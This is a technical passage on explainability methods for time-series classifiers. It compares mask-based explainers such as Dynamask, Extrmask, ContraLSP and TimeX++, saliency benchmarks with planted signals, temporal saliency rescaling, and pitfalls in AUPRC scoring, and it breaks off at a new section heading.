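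In the series (0, 1, 4, 2, 0), a score of zero replaces the 4 with 2.33 under the moving average, 2.5 under the past-only average (both with W = 1), and 2.34 under the blur (σ_max = 1). All three flatten the peak without an implausible jump. But each average includes the observation itself, so part of the peak remains. Where a channel is steady, the replacement also changes almost nothing.

Dynamask minimises L_e + λ_a · L_a + λ_c · L_c, where

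L_e = −Σ_t Σ_c p_(t,c) · ln p̃_(t,c),

L_a = ‖sort(M) − r_a‖²,

L_c = Σ_t Σ_d |m_(t+1,d) − m_(t,d)|.

The error term L_e is the cross-entropy between the original class probabilities p and the probabilities p̃ for the altered series. The area term L_a sorts the scores and compares them with r_a, a list in which a chosen fraction a of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. With five observations and a = 0.4, the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.2) incur a penalty of 0.10, while five scores of 0.4 incur 1.2. A penalty on the sum of the scores, which earlier methods used, would be the same for both masks, since each adds up to 2. The last term, L_c, penalises jumps in the scores between neighbouring time steps.

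The search starts with every score at 0.5 and typically takes 1,000 steps. The weight λ_a is small at first, so the scores of influential observations rise. It then grows by a factor of up to 1,000, which pushes all scores towards 0 or 1.

If the user doesn't know what fraction to keep, Dynamask can fit masks of several sizes and choose the smallest one whose error is below a threshold. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this the extremal mask. In one of their experiments, finding it took about 50 seconds per series.

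### Mask information and entropy

Crabbé and van der Schaar also define two measures for any set A of observations:

information = −Σ_A ln(1 − m),

entropy = −Σ_A [m · ln m + (1 − m) · ln(1 − m)].

Suppose one set of ten observations has three scores of 0.9 and seven of 0, and another has ten scores of 0.5. Both sets contain about 6.9 units of information, but the entropy is 0.98 for the first and 6.93 for the second. The first set has lower entropy because it clearly selects three observations, whereas a score of 0.5 leaves the reader unsure whether an observation matters.

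Neither measure shows whether the selection is correct, so the experiments compute both over the observations known to be important. Information also rises steeply as a score approaches 1. A single score of 0.999 adds about as much information as ten scores of 0.5, and a score of exactly 1 makes the total infinite.

### How well Dynamask finds known answers

Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a known formula instead of a trained model. The series have 50 channels and 50 time steps. The output is the sum of the squared values of the important channels at the important steps, and zero at all other steps. About 5 percent of the observations matter. Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58 when the important observations lay in only five channels and 0.68 when they lay in only five time steps. Occlusion, permutation, integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley value sampling had AURs between 0.14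 and 0.16. Every method had an AUP of 0.99 or 1.00.

AUR is the average rescaled score of the important observations, so the other methods can have low AUR values even if they found most of those observations. With a zero baseline, IG gives each important observation its squared value, which is exactly its contribution, and gives all the others zero. A few squares are much larger than the rest, so most scores are far below 1 after rescaling. Dynamask has a higher AUR because its scores are nearly binary. That helps a reader who wants a clear selection, but it discards correct information about how much each observation contributed.

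On the State data, where a hidden state selects the channel that determines the label, Dynamask had an AUP of 0.88 and an AUR of 0.70, compared with 0.56 and 0.78 for IG. IG gave 87 percent of the observations a rescaled score above 0.5, while Dynamask did so for 32 percent, close to the correct share of one third. However, Crabbé and van der Schaar searched only mask sizes between 15 and 35 percent, which largely prevented Dynamask from marking far too many observations.

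Later papers did not reproduce this advantage in precision. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, repeated the experiment and attributed the different results to faults in Dynamask's original code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, also ran a State experiment, though their data may differ somewhat. The table gives AUP followed by AUR.

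| Source | Dynamask | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.78 |
| Enguehard | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.92, 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36, 0.79 | 0.93, 0.34 |

AUPRC would not settle the matter, because it is unreliable for nearly binary masks with many tied scores.

For the MIMIC-III mortality task, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a deletion variant of Dynamask, which looks for a small set of observations whose replacement changes the prediction as much as possible. Replacing the observations it selected changed the predictions more than replacing those chosen by other methods. But the test measured almost exactly what the variant had optimised. The variant replaced observations with a long moving average, and the test replaced them with the channel's average over the patient's stay.

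### Learning the replacement values: Extrmask and ContraLSP

Enguehard's method, Extrmask, addresses a weakness of replacements based on nearby values. Suppose a series has a regular spike every few hours and the model responds only to an unusually large one at the end. Averaging away an ordinary spike breaks the rhythm and may shift the prediction, so that spike wrongly appears important. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. Extrmask therefore trains a neural network, usually a bidirectional GRU, to generate the replacement series NN(x). It trains the network and the mask together by minimising

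λ_1 · Σ|m| + λ_2 · Σ|NN(x)| + L_e.

Without the middle term, the network could copy the original series, and the mask could then fall to zero everywhere without changing the prediction. The penalty pulls the replacements towards zero, which is the dataset average if the data are standardised.

On the State data, Extrmask had an AUP of 0.89 and an AUR of 0.78, better than Dynamask on both. On the mortality task, Enguehard set the highest-scoring 20 percent of observations to zero and measured the cross-entropy between the old and new predictions. The cross-entropy was 0.318 for Extrmask, 0.106 for Dynamask and at most 0.128 for the other methods.

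Little of this gain came from learning the replacements. A version that had no network and always used zeros reached 0.305. When the test used each patient's own averages instead, the figures were 0.118 for Extrmask, 0.116 for the version with zeros and 0.097 for Dynamask. Enguehard suggests that Dynamask did worse because it replaced values with the patient's own average, and many measurements hardly change during a stay.

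Liu and colleagues see two further risks in learned replacements. Values near zero may be unrealistic at times when every class has values well away from zero, while values near the original may still reveal the class. Their method, ContraLSP, tries to make each replacement resemble a different kind of series. It sorts the replacement series into two clusters by similarity. For each one, it computes the average distance D_own to nearby members of its own cluster and D_other to random members of the other cluster. The replacement network then minimises

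max(0, D_other − D_own − b) + Σ|NN(x)|,

which penalises replacements that are more than b farther from the other cluster than from their own. The procedure doesn't use class labels, so the clusters need not match the classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements may therefore be too weak as counterexamples.

ContraLSP also uses sparse gates. Each score is min(1, max(0, μ + ε)), where μ is learned and ε is random noise added during training. The penalty adds up the probabilities that the gates are open, instead of the sizes of the scores. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces this penalty only slightly, so scores tend to settle near 0 or 1. A small network takes the series' trend as input and adjusts μ to make the mask smoother over time.

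In the known-formula experiment with few important time steps, ContraLSP had an AUR of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for Extrmask and 0.67 for Dynamask. On the State data, its AUP was 0.90 and its AUR was 0.81. Removing the trend network, which smooths the mask, lowered the AUP to 0.77. Removing the contrastive loss, which helps learn the replacement values, lowered it only to 0.88, so smoothing mattered more on these data than the replacements that motivated the method.

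### Training a network to produce the masks: TimeX and TimeX++

Dynamask, Extrmask and ContraLSP all run the original classifier on altered series, which may be off-distribution inputs. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, avoid this with TimeX. They copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on masked series, while a separate transformer learns to produce a mask for any input. The copy has to imitate the original in the following sense:

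L_MBC = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j [D(z_i, z_j) − D(z′_i, z′_j)]².

Here z_i is the original classifier's internal representation of series i, z′_i is the copy's representation of the masked series, N is the number of series in a training batch and D is cosine similarity. If the original represents two patients similarly, the copy should too. Another term compares the two models' predictions in the same pairwise way.

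TimeX uses binary masks during training because continuous ones can rank observations wrongly. In the largest-value detector, a mask that scores step 2 at 0.8 and step 5 at 0.9 shrinks the spike at step 2 from 5 to 4 and the spike at step 5 from 4 to 3.6. Step 2 still determines the output, although the mask ranks step 5 higher. On electrocardiograms, switching to continuous masks lowered AUR from 0.45 to 0.16.

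The main objection to TimeX is that its masks explain a copy of the classifier rather than the classifier itself. The copy is trained to match the original's representations and predictions, which makes it more likely to use the same time steps but doesn't guarantee it. TimeX also needs access to the classifier's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an API.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *TimeX++* that the copy may learn to read the class from the mask, which they call signalling. In their example, each value in a series is randomly 1 or −1, and the class is 1 if the value at one particular step is positive and 0 otherwise. A correct mask shows that step, but a mask could instead show a −1 from another step whenever the class is 1 and a 1 from another step whenever the class is 0. A second model trained on these masked series could predict every class correctly,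 even though the masks never show the step that determines the class.

TimeX++ therefore returns to the original classifier and tries to give it realistic inputs. A network receives the mask and the series and generates a new series x̃. Training minimises

L_LC + α · L_M + β · (L_KL + L_dr).

The first term is the difference between the classifier's predictions for x and x̃. L_M controls the mask's size and smoothness, and L_KL keeps the generated series close to the distribution of the data. L_dr keeps x̃ close to a reference series that has the true values where the mask keeps an observation and random noise elsewhere.

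The table gives AUPRC for two artificial datasets with planted patterns and for electrocardiograms. The classifiers are transformers, but Queen and colleagues report that TimeX also did well with an LSTM and a convolutional network.

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Dynamask | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| TimeX | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
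| TimeX++ | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

TimeX++ improves most over TimeX on electrocardiograms, where the "correct" answer is the QRS interval, so the scores there mainly measure plausibility. Dynamask does worse than IG on all three datasets.

On SeqComb-UV, the generated series had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.06 from the original data, compared with 0.32 to 0.50 for simpler replacements. But by maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of distance, series with gaps filled by random noise were closer to the original data than the generated ones.

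TimeX and TimeX++ also don't strictly search for the smallest mask. For an observation that the mask keeps with probability π, both methods charge

π · ln(π/r) + (1 − π) · ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)),

and both set r to 0.5. This penalty is zero at π = 0.5 and equally large at 0.1 and 0.9, so it gives no preference to small masks. With r = 0.1, the penalty would be zero at 0.1 and 1.76 at 0.9.

A network that produces masks must also generalize to series unlike its training data, whereas Dynamask fits a new mask to each series. *TimeSAE*, which uses a sparse autoencoder instead of a mask network, tests explainers on such data and reports that its explanations are more faithful than those of TimeX or TimeX++.

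### Sufficient and necessary evidence

A mask that preserves the prediction shows one sufficient set of observations, but there may be others. Either of the detector's two spikes is enough to keep the alarm on, so the smallest mask contains only one. A reader could wrongly conclude that the other is irrelevant.

The deletion variant has to select both spikes. If a model instead raised an alarm only when two spikes occurred together, preserving the alarm would require both spikes, and removing either one would stop it. Fitting both kinds of mask therefore helps distinguish interchangeable evidence from evidence that works only in combination.

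The deletion objective is harder to specify, however, because the prediction could change in many ways. Enguehard's deletion version of Extrmask used the model's output on an all-zero series as its target. On the State data, this version had an AUR of 0.86, but its AUP was only 0.35, compared with 0.89 for the preservation version.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extend TimeX++ to address the same issue. They combine the mask with a counterfactual, an altered series that the classifier assigns to a different class, and penalise changes outside the mask. If the class changes, they take this as causal confirmation that the masked region matters. But failure to change the class does not show that the region is irrelevant, because changing only one of the detector's spikes leaves the alarm on.

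A mask can also preserve the prediction because the replacement values produce it on their own. Suppose a mortality model predicts survival for a patient whose values are all average. If it also predicts survival for another patient, replacing that patient's entire record with averages may leave the predicted class unchanged. A small mask then shows little about which observations the model used, and an area term that requires the mask to keep 10 percent of them will select some whether or not they matter.

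### Replacements that carry the class

A learned replacement can preserve the prediction by reproducing evidence that the mask has removed, so Enguehard adds a penalty against this, weighted by λ_2. In tests on the State data, lowering λ_2 from 1 to 0.1 reduced the AUR from 0.75 to 0.08, because the replacement network could reproduce the series and the mask no longer had to keep most of the important observations.

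TimeX++ has a similar weakness, since its generator receives the whole original series. When Liu and colleagues removed L_dr, which ties the generated series to the reference, AUPRC on electrocardiograms fell from 0.66 to 0.15. The penalties evidently help, but they don't guarantee that the replacement values contain no class information. A direct check is to set every score to zero and run the classifier on the replacements alone. If it still predicts the original classes for most series, the replacements contain enough evidence for the prediction, and the masks are unreliable.

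Fixed replacements avoid this kind of learned leakage, although a patient's own average can still reveal a persistent fever.

### Evidence against the predicted class

A mask can usually preserve a confident prediction without keeping the evidence against it. Suppose a fever adds 6 to the quantity inside a model's sigmoid and normal blood pressure subtracts 2, so the predicted risk of death is 0.982. Dropping the blood pressure raises the predicted risk to 0.998 but increases the cross-entropy by only 0.02, so even a light penalty on the mask's size will remove the blood pressure.

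The objection is weaker for uncertain predictions. If the fever adds only 2.4, the risk is 0.60 with the blood pressure and 0.92 without it. Dropping the blood pressure then raises the cross-entropy by 0.38, so the mask will probably keep it. But the scores are unsigned, so a clinician would see two highlighted measurements without learning that the fever raises the risk and the blood pressure lowers it. Enguehard names this as a limitation of the approach. Occluding each highlighted observation separately would show the direction of each effect in this example, but not in cases where the evidence is duplicated.

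### Penalties and starting points

The same classifier and series can produce quite different masks under different settings. For Extrmask on the State data, with λ_2 fixed at 1, Enguehard found the following:

| λ_1 | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

On artificial data, the known answer shows that 1 is a good choice. A hospital has no such answer to guide it.

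The mask also depends on the replacement rule. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks to 100 State series with each of Dynamask's three rules. The masks from any two rules agreed on 80 to 85 percent of the observations. Since about a third of the observations are important, two unrelated masks of that size would agree on about 56 percent.

The initial scores can determine which of several sufficient sets the search finds. If every score starts at 0.5 and the replacement value is zero, the detector's spikes at steps 2 and 5 start at 2.5 and 2. Only the larger spike affects the output, so the error term raises the score of step 2 but has no effect on the score of step 5. If the score of step 5 starts at 0.9 instead, its spike starts at 3.6 and the search selects step 5. Crabbé and van der Schaar start all scores at 0.5 to avoid favouring any observation, but equal scores still favour the larger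 spike.

Refitting the mask from several random starting points would reveal some of these alternatives. To choose the mask's size, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest starting with a small area and gradually increasing it, so that observations appear in order of importance. In the detector, nothing would favor step 5 as the second step to appear, because once the mask keeps step 2, adding step 5 doesn't change the output.

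## What tests with planted signals show: maps often find the right time step and the wrong channel

Two maps of the same prediction can disagree, as masks with different starting points sometimes do. One way to judge between them is to test the methods on artificial data with a planted signal. Ismail and colleagues ran such a test in 2020 on ten saliency methods and four types of network. The maps often marked the right time steps, but they marked almost every channel at those steps, so a reader could not tell which measurement was responsible.

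### Seventy datasets with a box of shifted values

Each series in the benchmark has 50 time steps and 50 channels, or 2,500 observations. One of seven random processes generates each channel independently. Some produce plain noise or noisy sine waves, and others produce series in which each value depends on earlier ones. As in their earlier box experiments, Ismail and colleagues then added 1 to every value inside a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so the observations in the box are the informative ones.

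Combining ten layouts of the box with the seven processes gives 70 datasets. In the Middle Box layout the box stays in the centre, and in Moving Box it moves from series to series. Both come in a normal size, covering more than 35 percent of the observations, and a small size, covering less than 10 percent. Rare Time confines the signal to a few steps but includes most channels, while Rare Feature confines it to a few channels over most steps. In these two layouts the box covers less than 5 percent of the observations, and each has a fixed and a moving version. In the remaining two layouts, the class depends on the box's position, either in time or among the channels, and not on the sign of the shift.

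The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. The reported results cover only models with accuracy above 95 percent, which excludes networks that never learned the signal. Six of the ten saliency methods use gradients, including DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines. The other four are feature occlusion, ablation, permutation and Shapley value sampling. As a control, Ismail and colleagues shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

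Because they had generated the data, they could replace removed observations with fresh draws from the process that produced the background. This largely avoids off-distribution inputs, although the network never saw a series with half a box in training. They replaced the highest-scoring observations that together held 10 percent of the map's total saliency, then 20 percent, and so on, and measured the accuracy each time. They used shares of the total instead of numbers of observations because scores fall off roughly exponentially with rank and neighbours in the ranking can have very different scores.

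Precision and recall at each cut also weight the observations by their saliency R:

precision = (sum of R over highlighted informative observations) / (sum of R over all highlighted observations),

recall = (sum of R over highlighted informative observations) / (sum of R over all informative observations).

Suppose four informative observations score 5, 3, 0 and 0, and one noise observation scores 2. A cut at 80 percent of the total highlights the 5 and the 3. Weighted precision and weighted recall are both 1, although the cut misses two of the four informative observations. An informative observation with a score of zero doesn't lower weighted recall. That is reasonable if the network doesn't use the observation, but it means that weighted recall can't be compared with the ordinary recall in other papers.

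### What the maps found

The type of network had the largest effect on precision and recall. The saliency methods differed little by comparison, and many results were close to those of the shuffled control. For the plain LSTM, deleting the observations ranked highest by a saliency method lowered accuracy about as much as deleting random ones, whichever method was used.

Ismail and colleagues also scored time steps and channels separately. They counted a time step as informative if any channel carries the signal at that step, and a channel as informative if it carries the signal at any step. Scores were higher for time steps than for channels, where recall was very high but precision was very low. For example, suppose the signal covers 5 time steps and 2 of 50 channels, and a map marks all 50 channels at those 5 steps. The map has perfect precision and recall for time steps. For channels,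 its recall is 1 but its precision is only 2/50, or 0.04.

The accuracy test did not agree well with precision and recall. The methods that lowered accuracy fastest usually scored lowest on both. This can happen when a map's few highest scores fall on observations that the network needs, while most of the remaining saliency is spread over noise. Even a perfect map may lower accuracy slowly, because a box contains so much duplicated evidence. Suppose a network averages all 875 observations in a box that covers 35 percent of a series, and the background is independent noise with a variance of 1. The network would still be right about 95 percent of the time if 826 of those observations were replaced with noise.

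Ismail and colleagues then gave the same data to a convolutional network for images, which treats the table of steps and channels as a picture. Its maps distinguished the informative observations from the others, while the TCN's maps again highlighted whole time steps. The researchers also reshaped the handwritten digits in MNIST, which measure 28 × 28 pixels. The TCN's maps were clear when it read each digit as a single channel of 784 steps, but much harder to interpret when the digit was split into two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. Ismail and colleagues don't recommend treating time series as images, because this often makes the classifier worse.

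The pattern also appears on real data with FIT, which is not a gradient method. In maps for the MIMIC-III mortality task, Leung and colleagues observed that FIT tends to mark many channels at the same time step.

### Why the channels blur together

Ismail and colleagues conclude that saliency maps fail when the time and channel axes are both present, but they don't give a mathematical reason. Vanishing saliency can't fully explain the failure, because three of the four networks have the problem without suffering from vanishing gradients, as they note in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers.

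For gradient maps, part of the explanation probably lies in how these networks read their input. LSTMs, TCNs and transformers normally begin by combining all the channels into weighted sums. If the first layer reads one time step at a time, the gradient of the class score S is

∂S/∂x_(t,d) = Σ_k w_(k,d) · g_k(t),

where w_(k,d) is the weight of channel d in the k-th sum and g_k(t) is the gradient that reaches this sum at step t. The weights are the same at every step, and all the channels at a step share the same g. When g is large, every channel with a sizeable weight tends to score high, even if its own value was unremarkable.

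Suppose a network with two input channels, A and B, computes ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1) at every time step and adds up the results. If A is 3 at step 10 and every other input is zero, the gradient is 1 for both channels at step 10 and zero at all other steps. The map highlights the right time step, but it also highlights channel B, where nothing happened. If the network instead applied ReLU(x − 1) to each value separately, as a small image filter would, the gradient would be 1 only for channel A at step 10. This is consistent with the cleaner maps that Ismail and colleagues obtained from image networks and single-channel series.

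The gradient for B is correct, because raising B at step 10 would increase the score just as much as raising A. If B held a noise value of 0.5 instead of zero, it would have added 0.5 to the score, and a faithful map should show that contribution. Some of the "wrong" channels in the benchmark may therefore be channels whose noise affects the network's output. When the box moves among the channels, the network has to give all of them some weight, because each one is informative in some of the series.

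Training can make the problem worse. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, argue that ordinary training leaves gradients on irrelevant inputs that fluctuate sharply instead of staying near zero. Their remedy finds the observations with the smallest gradients during training, replaces them with random values from the same range, and adds a penalty if the prediction changes:

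loss = L(f(X), y) + λ · KL( f(X) ‖ f(X̃) ).

Here L is the usual classification loss, X̃ is the altered series and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty raised the precision and recall of maps from several gradient methods on multivariate time series. But noisy gradients alone don't explain why the false scores gather at the informative steps. Like input-cell attention, the penalty produces a different network, and it doubles the memory needed for training.

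Class activation maps have no channel scores, as *dCAM* (2022) notes. Feature occlusion in the benchmark replaced groups of observations from the same time step or from several steps, which may make the channels harder to tell apart. But none of this explains the poor results of feature ablation and permutation, which can alter a single observation at a time and don't use gradients.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

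Since maps were better at finding time steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed to handle the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works with any saliency method R:

1. Compute the map R(X) for the original series.
2. For each time step t, set all its channels to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the time score of step t.
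3. At every step whose time score exceeds a threshold α, set one channel to zero, compute the map again, and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the channel score. At the remaining steps, all channel scores are zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score.

TSR therefore measures how much masking changes the saliency map, not how much it changes the prediction. If the class score is a weighted sum of the observations, its gradient is the same for every input. Masking then never changes the gradient map, so TSR gives every observation a score of zero. TSR can work with gradients only where masking changes the gradient somewhere in the series.

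The text and the algorithm listing differ on the third step of TSR. In the text, TSR masks a channel at one time step, but in the listing it sets the channel to zero at every step. Under the listing, a channel would have the same score at all the steps that pass the threshold. If channel A matters only at step 10 and channel B only at step 30, and both matter equally, the product would mark both channels at both steps. That is the kind of error TSR was designed to correct, so the version in the text is more sensible to implement. The replacement value is also unclear, because the listing uses zero, while *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) reports that TSR replaces the masked value with the first feature value.

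The extra computation is considerable. Ismail and colleagues count about T + T(1 − α)D map computations, where α is now the fraction of time steps that the threshold excludes. For the intensive-care model, with 48 steps and 28 channels, this comes to 1,392 maps if every step passes the threshold and about 182 if only a tenth do. If each map uses integrated gradients with 50 points along the path, even 182 maps require about 9,100 gradient computations per prediction. They also describe a variant that scores each whole channel only once, which reduces the count to T + D maps, or 76 here. This variant has the weakness just described, since a channel's score can't vary over time.

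The gains on the TCN were moderate. The last column is the area under the accuracy curve as the highest-scoring observations are removed; lower is better. AUPR is the benchmark's name for AUPRC.

| Data and method | AUPR | AUP | AUR | Accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box, gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 |
| Middle Box, DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3 |
| Middle Box, TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2 |
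| Moving Box, gradient | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
| Moving Box, DeepSHAP | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1 |
| Moving Box, TSR with gradient | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

A normal-sized box covers more than 35 percent of the observations, so random scores would have a precision of at least 0.35. If these precision values come from boxes of that size, the plain gradient did no better than chance, and TSR raised its precision only slightly above that level.

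One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison with simple masking, and Ismail and colleagues reported further AUPR values in their reply to the reviewers. Masking here means replacing observations and recording the change in the loss.

| Data and network | Gradient | Masking | TSR with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box, LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.677 |
| Middle Box, TCN | 0.237 | 0.348 | 0.541 |
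| Middle Box, transformer | 0.288 | 0.382 | 0.437 |
| Rare Time, LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.218 | 0.180 | 0.378 |
| Rare Time, TCN | 0.334 | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Rare Time, transformer | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.307 |

TSR helped in five of the six cases but cut the TCN's score on Rare Time by more than two thirds. For the TCN on Middle Box, the gain was 0.304 here and 0.068 in the paper, so its size evidently depends on experimental details. Simple masking beat the plain gradient for two of the three networks on Middle Box, but it never beat TSR.

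TSR failed with SmoothGrad and, according to the supplement, with GradientSHAP. Both add random noise to the input, so two maps of the same series differ even when nothing is masked. TSR sums the absolute differences over the whole map, so in the benchmark 2,500 small random differences can hide the effect of masking one observation. Using the same noise for both maps might help.

WinTSR, by Islam and Fox, still multiplies time and channel scores, but it compares predictions instead of saliency maps, so it is much faster and doesn't need a second saliency method.

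### Does the classifier use the whole signal?

A planted signal shows where the information about the class is, but the classifier may not use all of it. In a Middle Box series with independent noise, each informative value averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that added up three of these values would be right 95.8 percent of the time. It would pass the benchmark's accuracy threshold while ignoring more than 870 informative observations. A faithful map of that classifier would have an ordinary recall of about 0.3 percent. Weighted recall would not penalize the omissions, but most later tests don't use it.

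The classifier can also rely on something outside the planted signal. In the layout where one class has an early box and the other a late one, a network can solve the task using only the early steps, which contain either a box or plain noise. For a series with a late box, a faithful map would then highlight the early steps, and the benchmark would count them all as errors.

Data preparation can create such a cue by accident. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted level shifts, pulses, sine waves and trends in single-channel noise series of 150 steps. The classes differed only in the pattern's height or in its length (30 steps for one class and 60 for the other). They trained two convolutional networks on each dataset and made maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

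Longer patterns would raise AUPRC even for random scores, so they corrected for the share of informative steps:

corrected AUPRC = (AUPRC − share) / (1 − share).

Correcting for chance reduces an AUPRC of 0.6 to 0.5 if the pattern fills 20 percent of the series, and to 0.33 if it fills 40 percent. After this correction, the maps were still better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. Averaging the scores for both classes in a benchmark would hide this difference.

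The exception was the dataset of level shifts with different lengths, where maps for the longer shift were close to random. Standardisation may be responsible. If each series is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a shift of 2 units over 30 steps lowers the background average to about −0.31, and the same shift over 60 steps lowers it to about −0.57. A network could then tell the classes apart by the background alone. Baer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the maps that look random would accurately show what the network uses.

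They also ran a deletion test on the same maps, and it often favoured the opposite class. The two kinds of score were weakly correlated. The planted location was known, so missing ground truth can't explain the disagreement. Either the deletion test responds to something besides the location of the signal, or the networks did not rely on the planted window in the way the other measure assumes.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues objected that most of its datasets were really images with one axis relabelled as time, so the conclusion might reflect how the data were made. Ismail and colleagues responded with a new dataset in which the class was the sign of a sum of values from different time steps, and reported the same pattern. The meta-reviewer was still unsure that the results carry over to real data but saw value in the datasets as a kind of unit test. That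 use is reasonable, because a method that can't find a large box in noise gives little reason to trust its maps of hospital records. Finding the box doesn't establish that the method will work on those records, though.

### The dispute over the State data

Which inputs count as important can also be disputed when a model predicts at every time step. In the State data, the hidden state selects one channel. Tonekaboni and colleagues count that channel as important only when the state changes, while Crabbé and van der Schaar count it at every step. Switching between these definitions reverses the ranking of methods.

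| Which steps count | FIT | Integrated gradients | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only changes of state | 0.171 | 0.041 | AUPRC |
| Every step | 0.44 | 0.56 | AUP |

FIT had the highest AUPRC under the narrower definition. Under the broader one, only RETAIN had a lower AUP than FIT, and Dynamask had the highest, at 0.88. Scores in the two rows aren't comparable, partly because one observation in three is important under the broader definition and only a few in a hundred are under the narrower one.

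Counting every step is the better choice for explaining the level of a prediction, since the label at each step depends on the selected channel's current value. Counting only changes of state is an imperfect match for FIT, even though FIT explains changes in the prediction, because the data contain fresh random values at every step. In the version by Tonekaboni and colleagues, the deciding value averages 1.6 in one state and −1.5 in the other, so a change of state moves it by about 3. Within a state, two consecutive values still differ by about 1 on average. A good classifier's prediction therefore shifts at every step, and the selected channel explains much of the shift. Counting only changes of state lowers FIT's score for reporting these shifts within a state.

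Neither definition describes everything a good classifier has to do. The classifier can't see the hidden state, so it must infer the state from the data before it knows which channel to use. Both deciding channels help with this, because each one's average differs by 2 units between the states. A map that gave some credit to the channel not currently selected could therefore be entirely faithful, yet both groups would count that credit as an error. They treat the rule that generated the labels as the correct answer, but a classifier can reach the same labels by a different calculation.

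### Tied scores and AUPRC

Even when there is agreement on which inputs matter, the ranking of methods can depend on how AUPRC is calculated. On the State data, Dynamask scores 0.278 and FIT scores 0.230 when straight lines join the points of the precision-recall curve. Without this interpolation, Dynamask drops to 0.038 and FIT to 0.194.

The difference comes from tied scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 observations are important, and a nearly binary mask gives the same top score to 300 observations, including all 10. Any threshold selects either all 300 or none of them, so the first real point on the precision-recall curve has a recall of 1 and a precision of 10/300, or 0.033. Software usually starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. Joining the two points with a straight line gives an area of 0.52, although no threshold achieves a precision above 0.033. Without interpolation, the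 area is 0.033.

This probably explains Dynamask's AUPRC of 0.503 on the Spike data, where only one observation is correct. A map that tied this observation with many others for first place would get slightly more than 0.5 from the straight line alone. Average ranks also depend on how ties are handled. On the State data, Dynamask's average rank for the important observations is 80 if every tied observation receives the best rank in its group, and 180 if it receives the group's average. WinIT's is 85 either way, so WinIT moves from just behind Dynamask to far ahead.

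The artefact is small when most of the tied observations are important, because the line then starts and ends at high precision. It therefore matters most when important observations are rare.

### Shared test data

Many papers have generated their own artificial series, which makes their results hard to compare. Dynamask's AUP on State data, for instance, varied widely between the papers discussed earlier. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates such data from a written definition. Each series is the sum of a background, such as noise or a random walk, and a pattern that identifies the class, such as a pulse or an oscillation. The package records the pattern's location as a table of zeros and ones. Users can place patterns in selected channels to test for the channel confusion that Ismail and colleagues found.

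The package also includes eight measures of how well a map matches the recorded location. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total saliency inside the pattern, which equals the weighted precision of the 2020 benchmark when the map highlights everything. The pointing game checks only whether the highest score falls inside the pattern. The package also offers AUPRC with the correction for the pattern's length. For this measure, it cites a 2025 study in which Baer and colleagues calculated AUPRC with straight-line interpolation, so users scoring nearly binary masks should check how the package treats ties.

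Two groups that use the same definition and random seed can test their methods on identical series, so the data can't explain any difference in their results. They still need to share the trained classifier, because retraining can change the scores considerably. The package assigns one class to each series, so it doesn't define which steps should count when a model predicts every hour.

Planting a pattern does not guarantee that a classifier uses it. Baer writes that an accurate classifier is usually assumed to probably rely on the pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes, but warns that differences in the signal's overall statistics can invalidate this assumption. A user can test for such a shortcut by replacing the pattern with background noise after all preprocessing and training a new classifier on the altered data. If the new classifier still does better than chance, the data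 contain a second cue, and a map that highlights the background may be right.

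## When the evidence is not at any one time step: frequency, trend and other spread-out properties

The planted signals in the previous section sit at known time steps, so a perfect saliency map could mark them. Many real classes differ instead in a property of the whole series, such as the pitch of a voice or the frequency of a vibration. A map over time steps cannot show such a property, even if every score in it is correct.

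### Two waves of different frequency

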